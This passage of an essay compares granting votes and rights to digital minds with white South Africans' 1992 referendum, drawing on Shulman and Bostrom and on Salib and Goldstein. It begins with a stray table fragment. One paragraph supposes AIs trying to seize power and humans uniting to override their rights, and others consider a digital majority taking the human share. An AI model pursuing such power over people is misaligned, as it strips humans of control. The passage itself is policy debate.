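| 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 56.1% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2,560 | 71.9% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 5,120 | 83.7% | 1.0% |

The digital minds have a simple majority after seven weeks and more than 70 percent after eight. A 75 percent rule, the strictest that the NP proposed, would protect the humans for only one more week. Making copies share votes works much better because extra copies then bring no extra votes.

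But the rule would be hard to enforce. Shulman and Bostrom note that an almost exact copy might count as either a new person or another instance of the same one, and a creator could alter each copy slightly to claim another vote. Officials would have to know which minds existed and where they came from. Shulman and Bostrom accept that society would need the power to govern what happens on any computer that could house digital minds, including privately owned ones. This would also intrude seriously on human owners.

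To judge whether a voting rule for digital minds is fair, Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. They think a limit on the votes of copies might pass, because humans who could duplicate themselves would need it too. Neutral wording is not enough to make a rule fair, since the NP's plan to give property owners extra local votes in South Africa did not mention race either. A limit on copies' votes is easier to defend because it addresses a real difference in how humans and digital minds could grow in number. A rule that gave every human two votes and every digital mind one would need some other justification.

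Humans could also limit the number of digital minds before any of them had a claim to vote. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce loyal supporters for any cause, a democracy has to change one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. White South Africans could not have controlled how many Black South Africans there were, although the homelands policy was meant to turn the majority into citizens of other states.

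### Approving talks before the terms

White voters in 1992 approved a negotiation whose outcome was unknown. Voters could take the same approach to digital minds by authorising talks, or a trial of limited rights, before deciding anything about the right to vote. This would suit such an uncertain issue, and Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems contract and property rights too early than too late. Humans could simply exploit weak AI systems, so giving up that advantage by granting them rights would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions. White South Africans waited, and negotiated only after a long ban on the ANC and a major uprising. That delay gives some support for acting early, because by 1990 many black South Africans had little reason to believe the government's promises.

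The danger of moving early is that voters might be unable to turn back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs tried to seize power, humans would unite to override the AIs' rights. This is more convincing for contract rights than for voting rights, because once newcomers can vote, the old electorate can no longer withdraw the newcomers' rights by itself through ordinary politics, as white voters could until April 1994.

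### The case for settling safeguards first, or refusing

A cautious voter could take a different lesson from 1992. White South Africans approved open-ended negotiations, and many of them got less protection than they had expected. Such a voter might refuse to approve any talks about digital minds until the safeguards were in writing. Those safeguards could include a ban on copying digital minds without approval, an independent judge of whether both sides had kept their commitments, and a second vote before anyone new joined the electorate.

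But written safeguards can fail too, as white Rhodesians found when the guerrilla movements would not accept theirs. In South Africa the protections that lasted, such as the bill of rights and independent courts, were mostly ones that the ANC also wanted. This suggests looking for safeguards for humans that digital minds would have their own reasons to keep. Shulman and Bostrom attempt this with their proposed division of resources. They suggest that humans could keep as little as 0.01 percent of a vastly richer economy and still be nearly as well off, by ordinary human standards, as if they had kept everything. The digital majority would still have to leave the human share alone.

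The argument for refusing digital minds any political standing is also stronger than the argument for refusing to share power was in 1992. White people who lost control of the state kept their votes and most of their property, and they lived among other humans with similar needs. Digital minds might need far less than humans to live on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if rapidly multiplying minds could claim an equal basic income, each payment might fall below what a human needs to survive.

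Refusing digital minds political standing might also wrong nobody, if the systems concerned had no experiences or interests. White voters in 1992 had no such excuse, because Black South Africans were human beings whose equal claim to vote did not depend on any unsettled theory of mind. With digital minds, voters could make either of two serious mistakes. Admitting systems that had no interests of their own would give extra votes to whoever built them. Excluding minds like Emma would deny a say to beings with a real claim to one, as the white electorate had done. A vote could not show which mistake they were making, since a majority cannot decide whether a machine has experiences.

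One way to avoid both mistakes is not to create minds whose claims would be so hard to judge. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that humans have moral reasons to oppose creating "posthumans" whose needs or status might outrank their own. Shulman and Bostrom reply that on many ethical views this would give up an immensely valuable future. They also separate the question of whether to create such minds from that of how to live with them, because once the minds exist, it is too late to decide not to create them.
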